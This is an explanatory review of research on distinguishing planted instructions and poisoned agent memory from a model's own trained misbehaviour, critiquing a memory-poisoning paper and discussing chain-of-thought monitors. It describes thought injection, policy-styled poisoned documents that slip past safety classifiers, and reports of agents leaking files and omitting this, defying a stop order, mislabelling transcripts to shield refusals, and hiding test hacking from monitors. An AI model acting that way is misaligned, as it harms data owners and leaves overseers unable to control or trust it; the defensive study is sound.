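# Telling externally induced reasoning apart from a model's own deceptive reasoning

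## Two causes that can produce the same bad reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Most current agents reason in writing before they act, and this text is called their chain of thought. When an agent does something harmful, its chain of thought often contains a reason for the action, and investigators want to know where that reason came from. A third party may have planted text in the material the agent was reading, or the model may have followed an aim or habit it acquired in training.

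In induced reasoning, a model reasons toward a harmful act and would not have done so without planted content. In model-originated deception, a model reasons toward misleading people because of its training, with no planted content needed. An operator who mistakes one for the other might retrain the model but leave the planted document in place, or delete a document but leave the trained behavior unchanged, and the harm can come back.

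### One leak, told twice

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise a folder of documents about a planned acquisition. The agent can read the folder and send email. Partway through, it writes in its chain of thought that the outside consultant will need the full bid file to check the figures, that sending it now will save a day, and that this falls within the task. It emails the confidential file to the consultant, whose address appears in the folder, and then writes a competent summary that doesn't mention sending the email.

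In the planted version, the consultant wrote one of the documents and hid a few sentences on its fourth page, phrased like a model's working notes: the consultant will need the bid file, and sending it is part of the task. The model adopted these sentences and acted on them. In the trained version, the consultant's document contained only figures. The model's training had rewarded finished work and rarely penalised shortcuts, so the model learned to tend to share too freely when time is short and to omit this from its reports.

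| Part of the transcript | Planted version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's standing instructions | Summarise accurately, keep files confidential | Same |
| User's request | Summarise the folder | Same |
| Documents the agent read | Figures, plus a few hidden sentences | Figures only |
| Chain of thought | The consultant needs the file; sending it is within the task | Same |
| Action | Email with the bid file attached | Same |
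| Final answer | Good summary, silent about the email | Same |

Both versions have counterparts in experiments. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked an agent to summarise a web page and gave it access to a machine that held a file of secrets. They hid a command to upload the file in the page, along with forged reasoning that justified the upload, and the models they tested complied in more than half of the trials. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, hid forged reasoning in an ordinary business document, and the agent's final answer usually didn't mention it.

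*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the trained version, in which a hospital assistant summarises patient records during an emergency. A doctor and a nurse exchange hurried messages about the next summary. Nobody mentions sending anything outside the hospital, but one of the assistant's tools can do so, and the assistant proposes uploading the records to an external service because time is short. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-5.5, working on a founder's laptop, found signs of fraud in the files. It passed its findings to a lawyer, and later warned the investors although the founder had told it to stop. This leak looks protective, and the model was open with the people it warned, so an act that originates with the model need not involve a wish to do harm.

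Only one row of the table differs, and searching the documents is sometimes enough to tell the two causes apart. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which fall for planted instructions often say so in their reasoning, for example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". But finding a suspicious passage does not prove that it caused the behavior, since the trained version of the agent would have sent the file even without it. A planted passage can also be hard to find, because it can read like company policy rather than an instruction, and it can reach the model from a store of notes that nobody thinks to search.

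### How planted text gets into the reasoning

A model's context, meaning all the input it has at one moment, is a single string of text. Illendula and colleagues illustrate this with a user asking an assistant to multiply 123 by 456. The string begins with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The user's question follows, then the model's reasoning that a calculation tool would help, the call to the tool, the tool's output (56,088), and the answer. Short markers called tags separate these parts, which researchers call roles.

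Ye and colleagues describe roles with different levels of authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output, including web pages and documents, as information, never as instructions. The reasoning role is unusual because it is meant to hold conclusions that the model then acts on, so the model trusts text in that role in a way it should never trust a web page.

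Nothing in how a language model works enforces the ranking. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and a sentence in a document enters that calculation in the same way as a sentence of reasoning. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such built-in separation, and the agency concludes that developers may never stop prompt injection as thoroughly as they stopped SQL injection, the attack on databases.

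Models instead learn a ranking from examples, and Ye and colleagues tested how reliable it is. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. When they then put text that sounded like a model's reasoning under the user's tag, the classifier still identified it as reasoning. In the four models they examined this way, how a passage sounded mattered more than its tag.

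First-person wording is therefore weak evidence of authorship. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters inserted a sentence into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, saying that it must leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list and that this was its "own decision". The model continued the reasoning and repeated that the decision was its own. The test is extreme, because an outside attacker usually cannot write into the reasoning block, but a reader of the finished chain of thought would have had no sign that anyone else had written part of it.

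### The vocabulary of attacks and aims

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect form: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source and never needs to talk to the agent. The planted text is illegitimate because it has no authority to instruct the agent, however it is phrased. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses the term "source role" for whether a piece of text counts as an instruction or as data, given the trusted request and the channel the text came through. A user who asks for a summary of an email has authorised the agent to read the commands in it, but not to obey them.

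Thought injection is prompt injection written to look like the model's own reasoning, as in the planted version of the leak. Memory poisoning plants content in a store that an agent consults in later sessions. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone uploads a document formatted as a compliance policy to a company's shared knowledge store. Months later, agents writing reports for the board retrieve it as guidance and include customer identifiers that company policy forbids.

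In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) call an agent misaligned if it pursues a goal that its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. Chen and colleagues give a more formal definition, which describes a scenario by its context, query and tools. If any of these carries malicious intent, or if someone has compromised the agent, a harmful action counts as misuse. If the scenario is benign but the agent is unreliable, the action is a malfunction. If the scenario is benign and the agent is reliable and uncompromised, the action is misalignment. By these definitions, the planted leak is misuse and the trained one is misalignment.

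Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) define scheming narrowly in *SchemeArena*, as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. By this definition, an agent that overshares and reports having done so is misaligned but not scheming. The paper also separates propensity (whether a model schemes unprompted) from capability (whether it can scheme when the context supplies a goal or a hint). Investigators looking for a cause mostly want to know about propensity, but the transcript of a successful leak is direct evidence only of capability.

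Research in this area often uses monitors and probes. A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags misconduct. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The role classifier that Ye and colleagues built is a probe.

### A working test of cause

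The planted and trained versions of the leak differ in what would have happened otherwise, and that suggests a test in two parts.

The first part compares how likely the act is with the suspect content present and with it absent. The investigator reruns the agent many times on the same folder, then removes only the hidden sentences and reruns it many times again. Models choose their words partly at random, so each condition yields a rate. If the agent mails the file in 90% of runs with the sentences and in 2% without them, the sentences caused nearly all of the leaks. If the rates are 90% and 88%, the sentences made little difference, even if they look incriminating. If the rates are 90% and 30%, at least two-thirds of the leaks that occur with the sentences present, (90 − 30) / 90, would not have happened without them.

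Das and colleagues ran this kind of comparison as a control. After using the system prompt to make agents misaligned, they repeated each scenario with a neutral prompt and the same tasks, tools and memory. In one scenario, a model froze an innocent customer's bank account in almost every run under the misaligned prompt and in none under the neutral one. The control justifies attributing the bad aim in that experiment to the prompt.

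Reading the transcript and judging which explanation is more plausible is unreliable if, as *AttriGuard* (2026) argues, attackers can easily manipulate judgments of plausibility. AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection, sorts an agent's actions into "intent-supported" ones, which the user's task justifies, and "observation-driven" ones, which depend on more influence from untrusted material than the task warrants. This works for blocking attacks, but diagnosis needs a third category for actions that come from the model's own habits, such as sending an email that the user's task doesn't justify and no document caused.

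The second part of the test measures how often the model acts this way in clean contexts, meaning other folders, recipients and tasks with no planted text. This is needed because a low rate in the original folder once the planted sentences are gone could mean that the model has no such habit, or only that nothing else in that folder triggered it.

Models differ enormously on this measure. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, ran models 100 times each in a scenario where they could leak confidential documents and no outsider had planted an instruction. DeepSeek V3.2 leaked in 98% of runs and Qwen 2.5 7B in 49%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stayed at 0 or 1%. If one of the last three models had sent the bid file, that alone would be strong evidence of something unusual in the context. If DeepSeek V3.2 had sent it, a planted passage would hardly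 be needed to explain it. These rates may not carry over to ordinary office work, because scenarios in this family put the model under pressure that such work does not, for example by threatening to shut it down. Some of the low rates may also understate how often models leak outside tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the study's blackmail scenario as a test, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

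### Cases that fit neither description

Poisoned training data is the most awkward case. Chen and colleagues describe agents in which an attacker has implanted a backdoor during training. Such an agent behaves normally under standard evaluation but carries out the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger appears, perhaps in a document it reads. Suppose the agent emails out files whenever it sees a certain project code. Removing the code from the folder stops the leak, and the agent leaks nothing when given other clean folders, so both parts of the test point to the context as the cause. But the code is not an instruction and would have no effect on a different model. Someone outside the company caused the leak by planting a fault in the model itself. Chen and colleagues classify backdoors as misuse, which seems right, but they also include the unintended side effects of narrow retraining,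 where it is hard to identify a misuser.

Other leaks involve neither an attacker nor a hidden aim. The user might have written "make sure the consultant has what he needs", and the agent read this more broadly than the user meant. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists misread goals and badly specified tasks, along with injected content, as ways an agent can cause harm even when its operator means well. In one example, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Rewording the instruction would probably change the rate a great deal, so the first comparison would identify the instruction as a cause, even though nobody planted it.

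A misaligned agent can pass its goal to another agent through a message. Das and colleagues built cases in which a misaligned agent could not act on its goal, so it left a note in shared memory, and a later agent with no such goal read the note and carried it out. The cause was external to the agent that acted, and an investigator who looked only at its session would find something very like memory poisoning. But the note came from a misaligned agent one session earlier, and no outsider was involved.

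The most common mixture may be text that works only on a model already inclined to comply. Lynch and colleagues measured something close to this. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt included a sentence saying that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 27.8% without the sentence, and 16.7% when the sentence said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way. The original sentence had this effect although it contained no request to mislabel anything. With the same sentence, GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in only 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The transcripts concerned matters that Claude models tend to care about, so the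 results are a poor basis for ranking models, but they do show that a sentence can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

Whether the cause is external or internal is therefore a matter of degree. In *From 8B to Frontier*, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in 54% of runs by default, in 12% when the system prompt added a line about safety, and in 100% when it said that all strategies were acceptable. Neither the model nor the prompt alone explains those numbers. Ruan and colleagues found the same mixture of causes across 400 scenarios and five agents. Some scheming occurred with no long-term goal in the context, and adding a goal sharply increased scheming in every model. Their rates are probably inflated, because they kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed when given a goal and a hint. For the leaked bid file, the useful finding would be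 two rates, one for the effect of the hidden sentences and one for how the model behaves without them. In many real cases, both will be well above zero.

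## A theorem and an experiment in which poisoned memory was blamed on the model

The example of agents copying customer identifiers into board reports, because an uploaded document looked like company policy, comes from an experiment on misdiagnosis. In a May 2026 paper, Ahad and colleagues planted such documents, so they knew the cause of the failures, and then checked whether existing tools would find it. They conclude that the tools identify the model as the cause, and they offer a proof that no audit of the model could do better. The experiment provides good evidence that the documents caused most of the failures, but much weaker evidence about how investigators would misdiagnose them. The proof also covers less than the researchers claim.

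### A reporting pipeline with one planted policy

The test system writes executive reports using three agents in sequence. The first retrieves the company's governance policies, the second summarises the obligations in them, and the third writes the report. All three use the same vector store, a database that here returns the three documents closest in meaning to each query. After every session, the system saves the agents' outputs to the store, where later sessions can retrieve them. The store starts with 90 ordinary policy documents and does not record who supplied each one. According to Ahad and colleagues, this is the default in LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three popular frameworks for building agents.

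The attacker can only upload one document. The document reads like internal policy and leads the agents to include an identifier that the rules forbid in these reports: a customer ID, an account number, a patient ID or a medical record number. Ahad and colleagues call the route a "Trust Laundering Chain". The attacker writes the document, the store keeps it alongside the real policies, and an agent retrieves it and complies. The agent treats the attacker's text as company policy, and the session log doesn't show who uploaded it.

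The researchers evaluated 70 of these documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Some cite a regulation and name the identifier. Others borrow vocabulary from all three agents' queries, so that each agent is likely to retrieve them. Ten describe a procedure from which an agent can infer the identifier but never name it. A language model drafted part of the collection from public material such as US security standards and European data-protection law, and the researchers wrote the rest.

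Three annotators, who believed they were vetting submissions to a compliance library, rated the machine-drafted documents for plausibility and for worrying language. The published cut-off for worrying language looks like a mistake. The scale runs from 1 ("highly concerning") to 5 (no concern), yet the researchers report keeping documents that averaged 2.5 or lower, which would be the ones that alarmed the annotators. They probably reversed the scale when writing it up, but their claim that human readers cannot tell these documents from real policy depends on which way the scale actually ran.

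### What the documents changed

The researchers applied the first part of the working test of cause to each document. The Causal Drift Gap is their name for the difference between the violation rates with and without that document.

The gap averaged 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI and the main agent in the study. For the other four models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B), it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Five of the 70 documents made no difference because gpt-oss-20b already broke the rule without them by putting the identifier in its reports. The researchers excluded these five, leaving 65 valid cases.

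The effect also lasted in a longer test, in which the researchers followed 14 of the strongest documents through 20 sessions on four models. By session five, the share of compliant outputs had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was still at that level at session 20. In the same pipelines without a planted document, the share rose slightly.

A text search found the forbidden field in 19% of outputs, but the violation rate rose to 88% when the researchers added the verdicts of an AI judge, Microsoft's Phi-4. They explain that many outputs convey the identifier without using the field's name. That may be true, but most of the violations then depend on the judgement of one small model, even though it should normally be clear whether a report contains a customer's account number.

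The five agent models were small and, by late 2026, old, but newer models are also vulnerable to memory poisoning. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and poisoned memories in six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and found them broadly susceptible. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, and poisoned all of them, though success varied a great deal between systems. These studies support the claim that a planted memory can steer a current model, but the claim that the model is then blamed still rests on the older experiment.

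### Classifiers that never saw the reasoning

Four safety classifiers, which are models trained to flag harmful or manipulative text, checked the pipeline when someone uploaded the document, at each of the three retrievals, and when the agents had finished the report. The paper's abstract reports zero detections for all four, but its results table shows zero only for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the uploads.

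All four classifiers caught ten documents written in the style of two older memory attacks, so they can detect some poisoned memory. Ahad and colleagues think the new documents got through because they were worded as policy. To test this, they stripped five of them down to bare orders. WildGuard blocked four of the five, which is good evidence for the explanation in its case. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each blocked one of the five and none of 65 policy-style documents. The evidence for these two is thin, because even if wording made no difference, a single blocked document would be one of the five bare versions 5 times in 70, or 7% of the time.

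The classifiers also never saw the agent's reasoning, which was the most useful text. gpt-oss-20b returns its reasoning in a separate field from its answer, and at the last checkpoint the classifiers received only the finished report. In 59 of the 65 valid cases, the reasoning cited the planted document as an authority before the agent complied. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes a classifier trained on records of agents at work and able to identify threats that emerge in "reasoning chains", but in this experiment that classifier received no reasoning chain.

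The reasoning might have passed review anyway, because an agent that writes that company policy requires an account number sounds conscientious, and nothing in the sentence is hostile. An investigator working after the event, however, already knows that the report contains a forbidden account number and wants to know why. In 90% of cases, the agent named the document to check in its reasoning. In the remaining six cases, it complied without mentioning the document, and reading the reasoning would not have helped.

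### Three attribution methods and 64 failures

To test where automated diagnosis places the blame, Ahad and colleagues applied three methods to 64 cases with confirmed harm. The methods come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had got an ordinary research question wrong. Each method gives a language model the log of a failed task and prompts it to name the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step at which it occurred.

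| Method | How the language model reads the log | Average accuracy at naming the agent, on Who&When | Verdicts on the 64 poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | The whole log in one go | 53.5% | 32 memory, 32 model |
| Binary search | Chooses the half containing the mistake, then halves again | 40.5% | 64 model |
| Step-by-step | From the start, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 64 ambiguous |

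Ahad and colleagues write in their abstract that attribution systems "consistently blamed the model", but only binary search did so consistently. Of the 192 verdicts, half blamed the model, a sixth correctly blamed memory, and a third were "ambiguous". They count ambiguous verdicts as errors, on the grounds that an organisation receiving one would retrain the model by default. But an investigator told that memory may be involved could just as well inspect the memory.

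More fundamentally, Zhang and colleagues built these methods to answer a different question. Their all-at-once prompt instructs the language model to name one agent, even if no agent made an obvious mistake. Their binary-search prompt allows only "upper half" or "lower half" as an answer. Neither prompt allows "memory" or "model" as an answer, so Ahad and colleagues must have changed the questions or translated the answers, and their description of the experiment gives no rule for doing so. If they counted any named agent as a verdict against the model, binary search would have scored 64 out of 64 whatever the logs contained.

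They also renamed the methods in ways that overstate what the methods do. They call binary search "log-counterfactual", although it doesn't rerun anything, and step-by-step "CoT attention", although it doesn't measure what a model attends to.

The test set also needed failures of both kinds to show whether a tool can distinguish the two causes. Memory poisoning was the designated cause of all 64 failures, and none came from a misaligned model with unpoisoned memory. A tool that always answered "memory" would have scored 100% on this set, just as binary search, which always answered "model", would have scored 100% on a set of misaligned models.

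### What the p-value compares

The paper judges the methods against a "natural-failure baseline" of 53.5%, the accuracy to expect on ordinary failures. This is the all-at-once method's average in Who&When across two types of system, with and without the right answer supplied. It is the wrong baseline for binary search, which averaged 40.5%. It also measures accuracy at picking one agent out of a small team, where random guessing is right 29% of the time in one type of system and 12% in the other. Choosing between memory and model is a different task, in which random guessing is right half the time.

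Ahad and colleagues report p = 5.21 × 10⁻²² for binary search. The arithmetic behind it is simple:

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²²

This is the probability that a method with a 53.5% chance of being right each time would be wrong 64 times in a row. With binary search's own 40.5%, the probability would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so correcting the baseline would not make the result look like chance. However, the calculation treats the 64 verdicts as independent, even though one method gave the same answer for all 64 logs from the same pipeline. The tiny probability confirms that binary search was not guessing at random. Ahad and colleagues also present it as empirical confirmation of their theorem, but it cannot confirm the theorem, because a tool poorly suited to the task would make the same 64 errors whether or not a better tool could exist.

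They also conclude that poisoned-memory failures must be harder to attribute than ordinary ones, because the all-at-once method scored 50% on them, compared with 53.5% on ordinary failures. On 64 cases, that is 32 correct answers instead of an expected 34, a difference well within chance even if the two tasks were comparable.

### The indistinguishability theorem

The theorem compares two pipelines. Pipeline I has a poisoned memory and an ordinary model. Pipeline II has a clean memory and a model trained to include the forbidden identifier at the same rate as Pipeline I. Each session leaves a log containing the documents the agents retrieved, what each agent wrote, the final report and the classifiers' verdicts. Ahad and colleagues claim that the logs of the two pipelines have the same probability distribution, so no audit of the model can tell them apart.

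Their proof starts from a log of Pipeline I and replaces the planted document with harmless filler. The filler's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning in the store, has the same norm (length as a vector) as the planted document's. This is supposed to keep the retrieval order unchanged. The proof then adjusts the model in Pipeline II until its violation rate matches Pipeline I's. They concede that the retrieved text now differs, but argue that this doesn't matter because the planted document looks like policy and every classifier passed it.

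Two of these steps fail. Search by meaning depends on the direction of an embedding, and two vectors of equal length can point in different directions, so a search that retrieves the planted document may not retrieve the filler. More seriously, the retrieved documents are part of the log by the paper's own definition. An auditor can read both logs, and they differ even though the classifiers did not flag the policy, because one contains a policy calling for account numbers and the other contains filler.

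A weaker version of the theorem is true. If both memories contain the planted document and the model in Pipeline II would have broken the rule anyway, the two logs can match word for word, including any reasoning that cites the document, even though the document affected only Pipeline I. For any log that poisoning produced, one can imagine a misaligned model that would have produced it too. This limit applies whenever causes are inferred from passive records, not just in cases involving memory.

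Even that limit does not lead to the wrong answer every time, as the paper maintains. When two explanations predict a log equally well, reading the log leaves the odds between them where they were:

odds after reading the log = odds before × 1

The prior odds can strongly favor one explanation, because they depend on how the model behaves in clean contexts, which is the second part of the working test. If the model had never included an account number in a thousand reports written from a clean memory, it would be natural to suspect an unfamiliar policy that required one. That evidence is not in the incident's log.

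The proof in the appendix ends with a much stronger claim, that no audit of the model can separate the pipelines, whether by red-teaming, activation analysis or behavioural retraining. But red-teaming, which means giving a model new inputs to provoke misconduct, could quickly distinguish them. If an auditor ran both models on a clean memory, the model from Pipeline II would by definition still break the rule at its usual rate, while the ordinary model would fall back to its baseline.

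The proof mentions activation analysis only in that list. The log contains nothing about the model's internal state, so no result about logs can settle what activations would reveal. The two models also have different weights, since one had extra training, so their activations will generally differ on the same input. Experiments would have to determine whether a probe could use this difference, but the proof gives no reason to think it couldn't.

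### Finding the document by taking it out

The paper's most useful result comes from a method that the theorem, read correctly, does not rule out, which Ahad and colleagues call Counterfactual Composition Testing. It runs the pipeline three times on the existing memory and checks whether the violation appears in at least two of the runs. If it does, the method removes the most frequently retrieved document and runs the pipeline three more times. If the violation persists, it puts the document back and removes the next one. It identifies the first document whose removal stops the violation as the cause. The method never judges whether a document looks suspicious, so a poisoned document gains no protection from being worded like a policy.

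The researchers tried the method on 25 attacks and 14 benign scenarios. In one attack the violation didn't recur, which left nothing to diagnose. In the other 24, it found the planted document 21 times (87.5%), and it raised no false alarms in the benign scenarios. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that traces poisoning through the content of documents, found none of the 25.

These figures slightly overstate the method's performance. They come from the last of six runs. Between runs, the researchers changed the voting procedure and replaced one of the planted documents, and they stopped at the run that met all their targets. Across the six runs, the method solved between 76% and 84% of all 25 attacks, and two runs produced a false alarm. The perfect score on 14 benign scenarios is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 19% would achieve it about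 one time in twenty.

The benign scenarios may also have been easy. The method stops as soon as its opening runs show no violation, so a well-behaved pipeline can cause a false alarm only by chance. The hard case is Pipeline II from the theorem, where the violation keeps recurring and no document is responsible. A good method should search the whole memory and flag no document. Ahad and colleagues never built that pipeline, although it matters most for telling induced reasoning from a model's own habits.

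The three failures come close to it. All involved gpt-oss-20b and health records, and the agent kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store from earlier sessions' outputs, combined with how this model responds to it. The behavior could therefore come from outputs that the planted document had already contaminated, or from a tendency the model would have shown anyway. Removing one document from the current store can't distinguish between these explanations, but restoring the store to its state before the upload and rerunning the pipeline would.

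Yang and colleagues observed the first of these in other memory systems. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may record what it did, which copies the poison into a new entry. Removal also works less well when an attacker spreads the attack across several documents and the violation still occurs if any one of them is missing. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the number of combinations to test doubles with each document added to the store. Pan and colleagues describe an even harder case, in which there is no false entry to find because the agent's later behaviour changed with the order in which it processed genuine experiences.

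The computation required is a smaller obstacle. With 91 documents in the store, the search takes at most 276 runs of the pipeline, three to confirm the violation and three for each removal. Starting with the most frequently retrieved documents usually shortens the search, since attackers need their document to be retrieved often. Other groups have adopted the same idea. *MemAudit* (2026) uses it to rank memories for deletion after an incident, and *MemPoison* (2026) uses it to check which planted records had any effect.

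### Warning signs and labels

Ahad and colleagues also propose watching for documents that are retrieved for too wide a range of queries. In their store, an ordinary policy was retrieved for at most one of the three agents' queries, while a planted one had to reach several agents to do much damage. Their score for a document is the average distance in meaning between the queries that retrieve it. The score perfectly separated 18 planted documents from 8 ordinary ones, using a threshold they had set just below the lowest planted score. When they rewrote planted documents to narrow their reach, none of the 25 variants both fell below the threshold and kept its effect.

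However, the published scores can't be right as defined. The distance between two queries is defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For three queries, the average distance can be at most 1.5, which occurs when they point 120 degrees away from each other. The paper reports 1.544 for planted financial documents, so that number must have come from some other calculation. The underlying idea, that an attack needs reach and that reach is visible, doesn't depend on that number.

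The remaining defence acts before any harm occurs, by recording where documents came from. When someone uploads a document from outside, the system stores the label "external" with it. When an agent later retrieves a labelled document, a text filter deletes phrases that resemble an order to include a field. An earlier system called FIDES also labels untrusted text, but it keeps the labels in a session's working state and loses them when the session ends. In the session after an upload, the stored labels blocked 107 of 110 attacks (22 documents on each of five models), while FIDES blocked 9, all of which did no harm in the first place.

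That 97% should be read alongside another test in the same paper, in which the labels and filter stopped all 24 attacks on financial reports but only 14 of 31 on health records. With gpt-oss-20b they stopped none of eight. The label survived in every case and the filter worked as designed, yet the model still produced patient identifiers, as it had when the researchers removed the document. Two other weaknesses are easier to exploit. An attacker can rephrase an order so that the filter doesn't recognise it, and an agent that summarises an external document may save the summary as an internal one, without the label. The label helps an investigator even when the filter fails, because it records that a document which shaped a report came from outside.

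### The retraining loop and the 31 companies

Ahad and colleagues argue that one misdiagnosis leads to another. A company sees the violation, blames the model and retrains it. The document stays in memory, so the violation returns and the company retrains again. They call this loop a mathematical consequence of their theorem, but they didn't retrain a model to test it. The loop is plausible, but retraining might also work. A model trained firmly enough never to print account numbers might ignore a policy that asks for them, though it would be somewhat less useful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey that cites the experiment as a case of poisoned memory mistaken for misalignment, makes the more cautious claim that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine memory. It attributes the mistake to incident records that show only the final answer or action and omit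 the stored material that shaped it.

The paper offers one piece of field evidence, stating that data from real incidents document 31 organisations "in this loop". The number comes from a report by Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Ahad and colleagues correctly describe these companies as the poisoners earlier in their paper, but treat them as victims in the discussion. Microsoft's report does not mention retraining or anyone blaming a model.

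Microsoft found 31 companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent similar links by email. A click opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for creating such buttons are freely available, and their makers market them as a way to get cited by AI.

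The report counts attempts but gives no success rate. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The setting also differs from the experiment's, because each link targets one person's assistant and works only if that person clicks it.

Still, the confusion that Ahad and colleagues worry about could easily arise here. Microsoft imagines a finance chief whose assistant strongly recommends a certain cloud provider, weeks after the executive clicked on a blog post and forgot about it. Anyone reading that conversation alone might conclude that the model is biased towards the provider. In many assistants, users can check whether a saved memory is responsible. It takes a minute to open the list of memories, find the entry and delete it, and users can then ask the same question again to see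 whether the assistant still prefers that provider.

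## What monitors learn from reading the chain of thought

Many monitors read the chain of thought, unlike the safety classifiers in the memory-poisoning experiment, and they catch a good deal of misconduct. But nearly all are built to judge whether an agent is misbehaving, and an investigator who already knows that it misbehaved wants to know why.

### From transcript to score

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) includes the full prompt of a monitor used at OpenAI. The monitor was GPT-4o, a chat model with no special training for the job, and it received the programming task followed by the agent's reasoning, commands and code changes. Under the prompt, which referred to the agent as a "student", the monitor had to judge whether the student had tried to hack the unit tests (small programs that check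 whether code works) by editing them, skipping them, or hardcoding part of the program to pass them. The monitor wrote a short report on these criteria and finished with A (the student hacked the tests) or B (did not).

Some monitors return a number instead. The one in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that an agent will carry out a planted instruction. An operator can then choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more misconduct but raises more false alarms. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks each step of reasoning as the model writes it and returns an error flag, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and an explanation.

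None of these outputs has a field for the source of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues even put the planted instruction in the monitor's prompt, which gave their monitors the source in advance.

A high suspicion score can't fill this gap. Suppose the agent with the bid file writes that it will send the file and leave this out of its summary. Any decent monitor would flag that sentence, but it helps to identify the cause only if one cause makes it more likely than the other:

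odds of planting after reading = odds before × P(text | planted) / P(text | trained)

When the ratio is 1, as it was for the matching logs in the memory-poisoning theorem, even an alarming sentence leaves the odds unchanged.

### What open admissions reveal about cause

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues lists prompt injection alongside exploiting flaws in a reward function and manipulating data. Models often reveal all three in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

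The paper gives two reasons for this openness. On hard tasks, a model needs the chain of thought as working memory, because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text it writes. On easier tasks, a model may think out loud just from habit. Obeying a planted order to send an email takes little reasoning, so a model that admits to following one probably does so mostly from habit. Korbak and colleagues warn that later training could remove this habit. Even when a model needs to write down its plan, it doesn't need to write down where the plan came from.

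A model that writes "Let's hack" in its chain of thought reveals an intention but not its origin. It could write this because training rewarded hacking or because a document in the repository recommended it. If an agent instead writes that a website told it to transfer money, an investigator can check the website.

But the agent can also name the wrong source. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested agents on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection whose standard attack signs the planted instruction with the user's name. The agents treated the instruction as the user's own, and one of them, gpt-oss, mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the injected actions. A monitor that trusted this reasoning would conclude that the user had asked for the harmful act.

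### The OpenAI study and later findings

Baker and colleagues built a monitor to watch a frontier model during training. The model had learned to pass tests without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment. A simple text search could find uses of these tricks afterwards, so the researchers could measure what share of them the monitor had caught. It caught 95% when given the model's reasoning and actions, and 60% when given only the actions.

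This was strong early evidence for reading the chain of thought, but the cause of the misconduct was already known. The model had learned the tricks because training rewarded them, not because an outsider had planted them. In another experiment, the researchers penalised a different agent whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Misconduct learned in training can therefore be missing from the chain of thought, so the lack of a stated bad aim is poor evidence that someone else supplied one.

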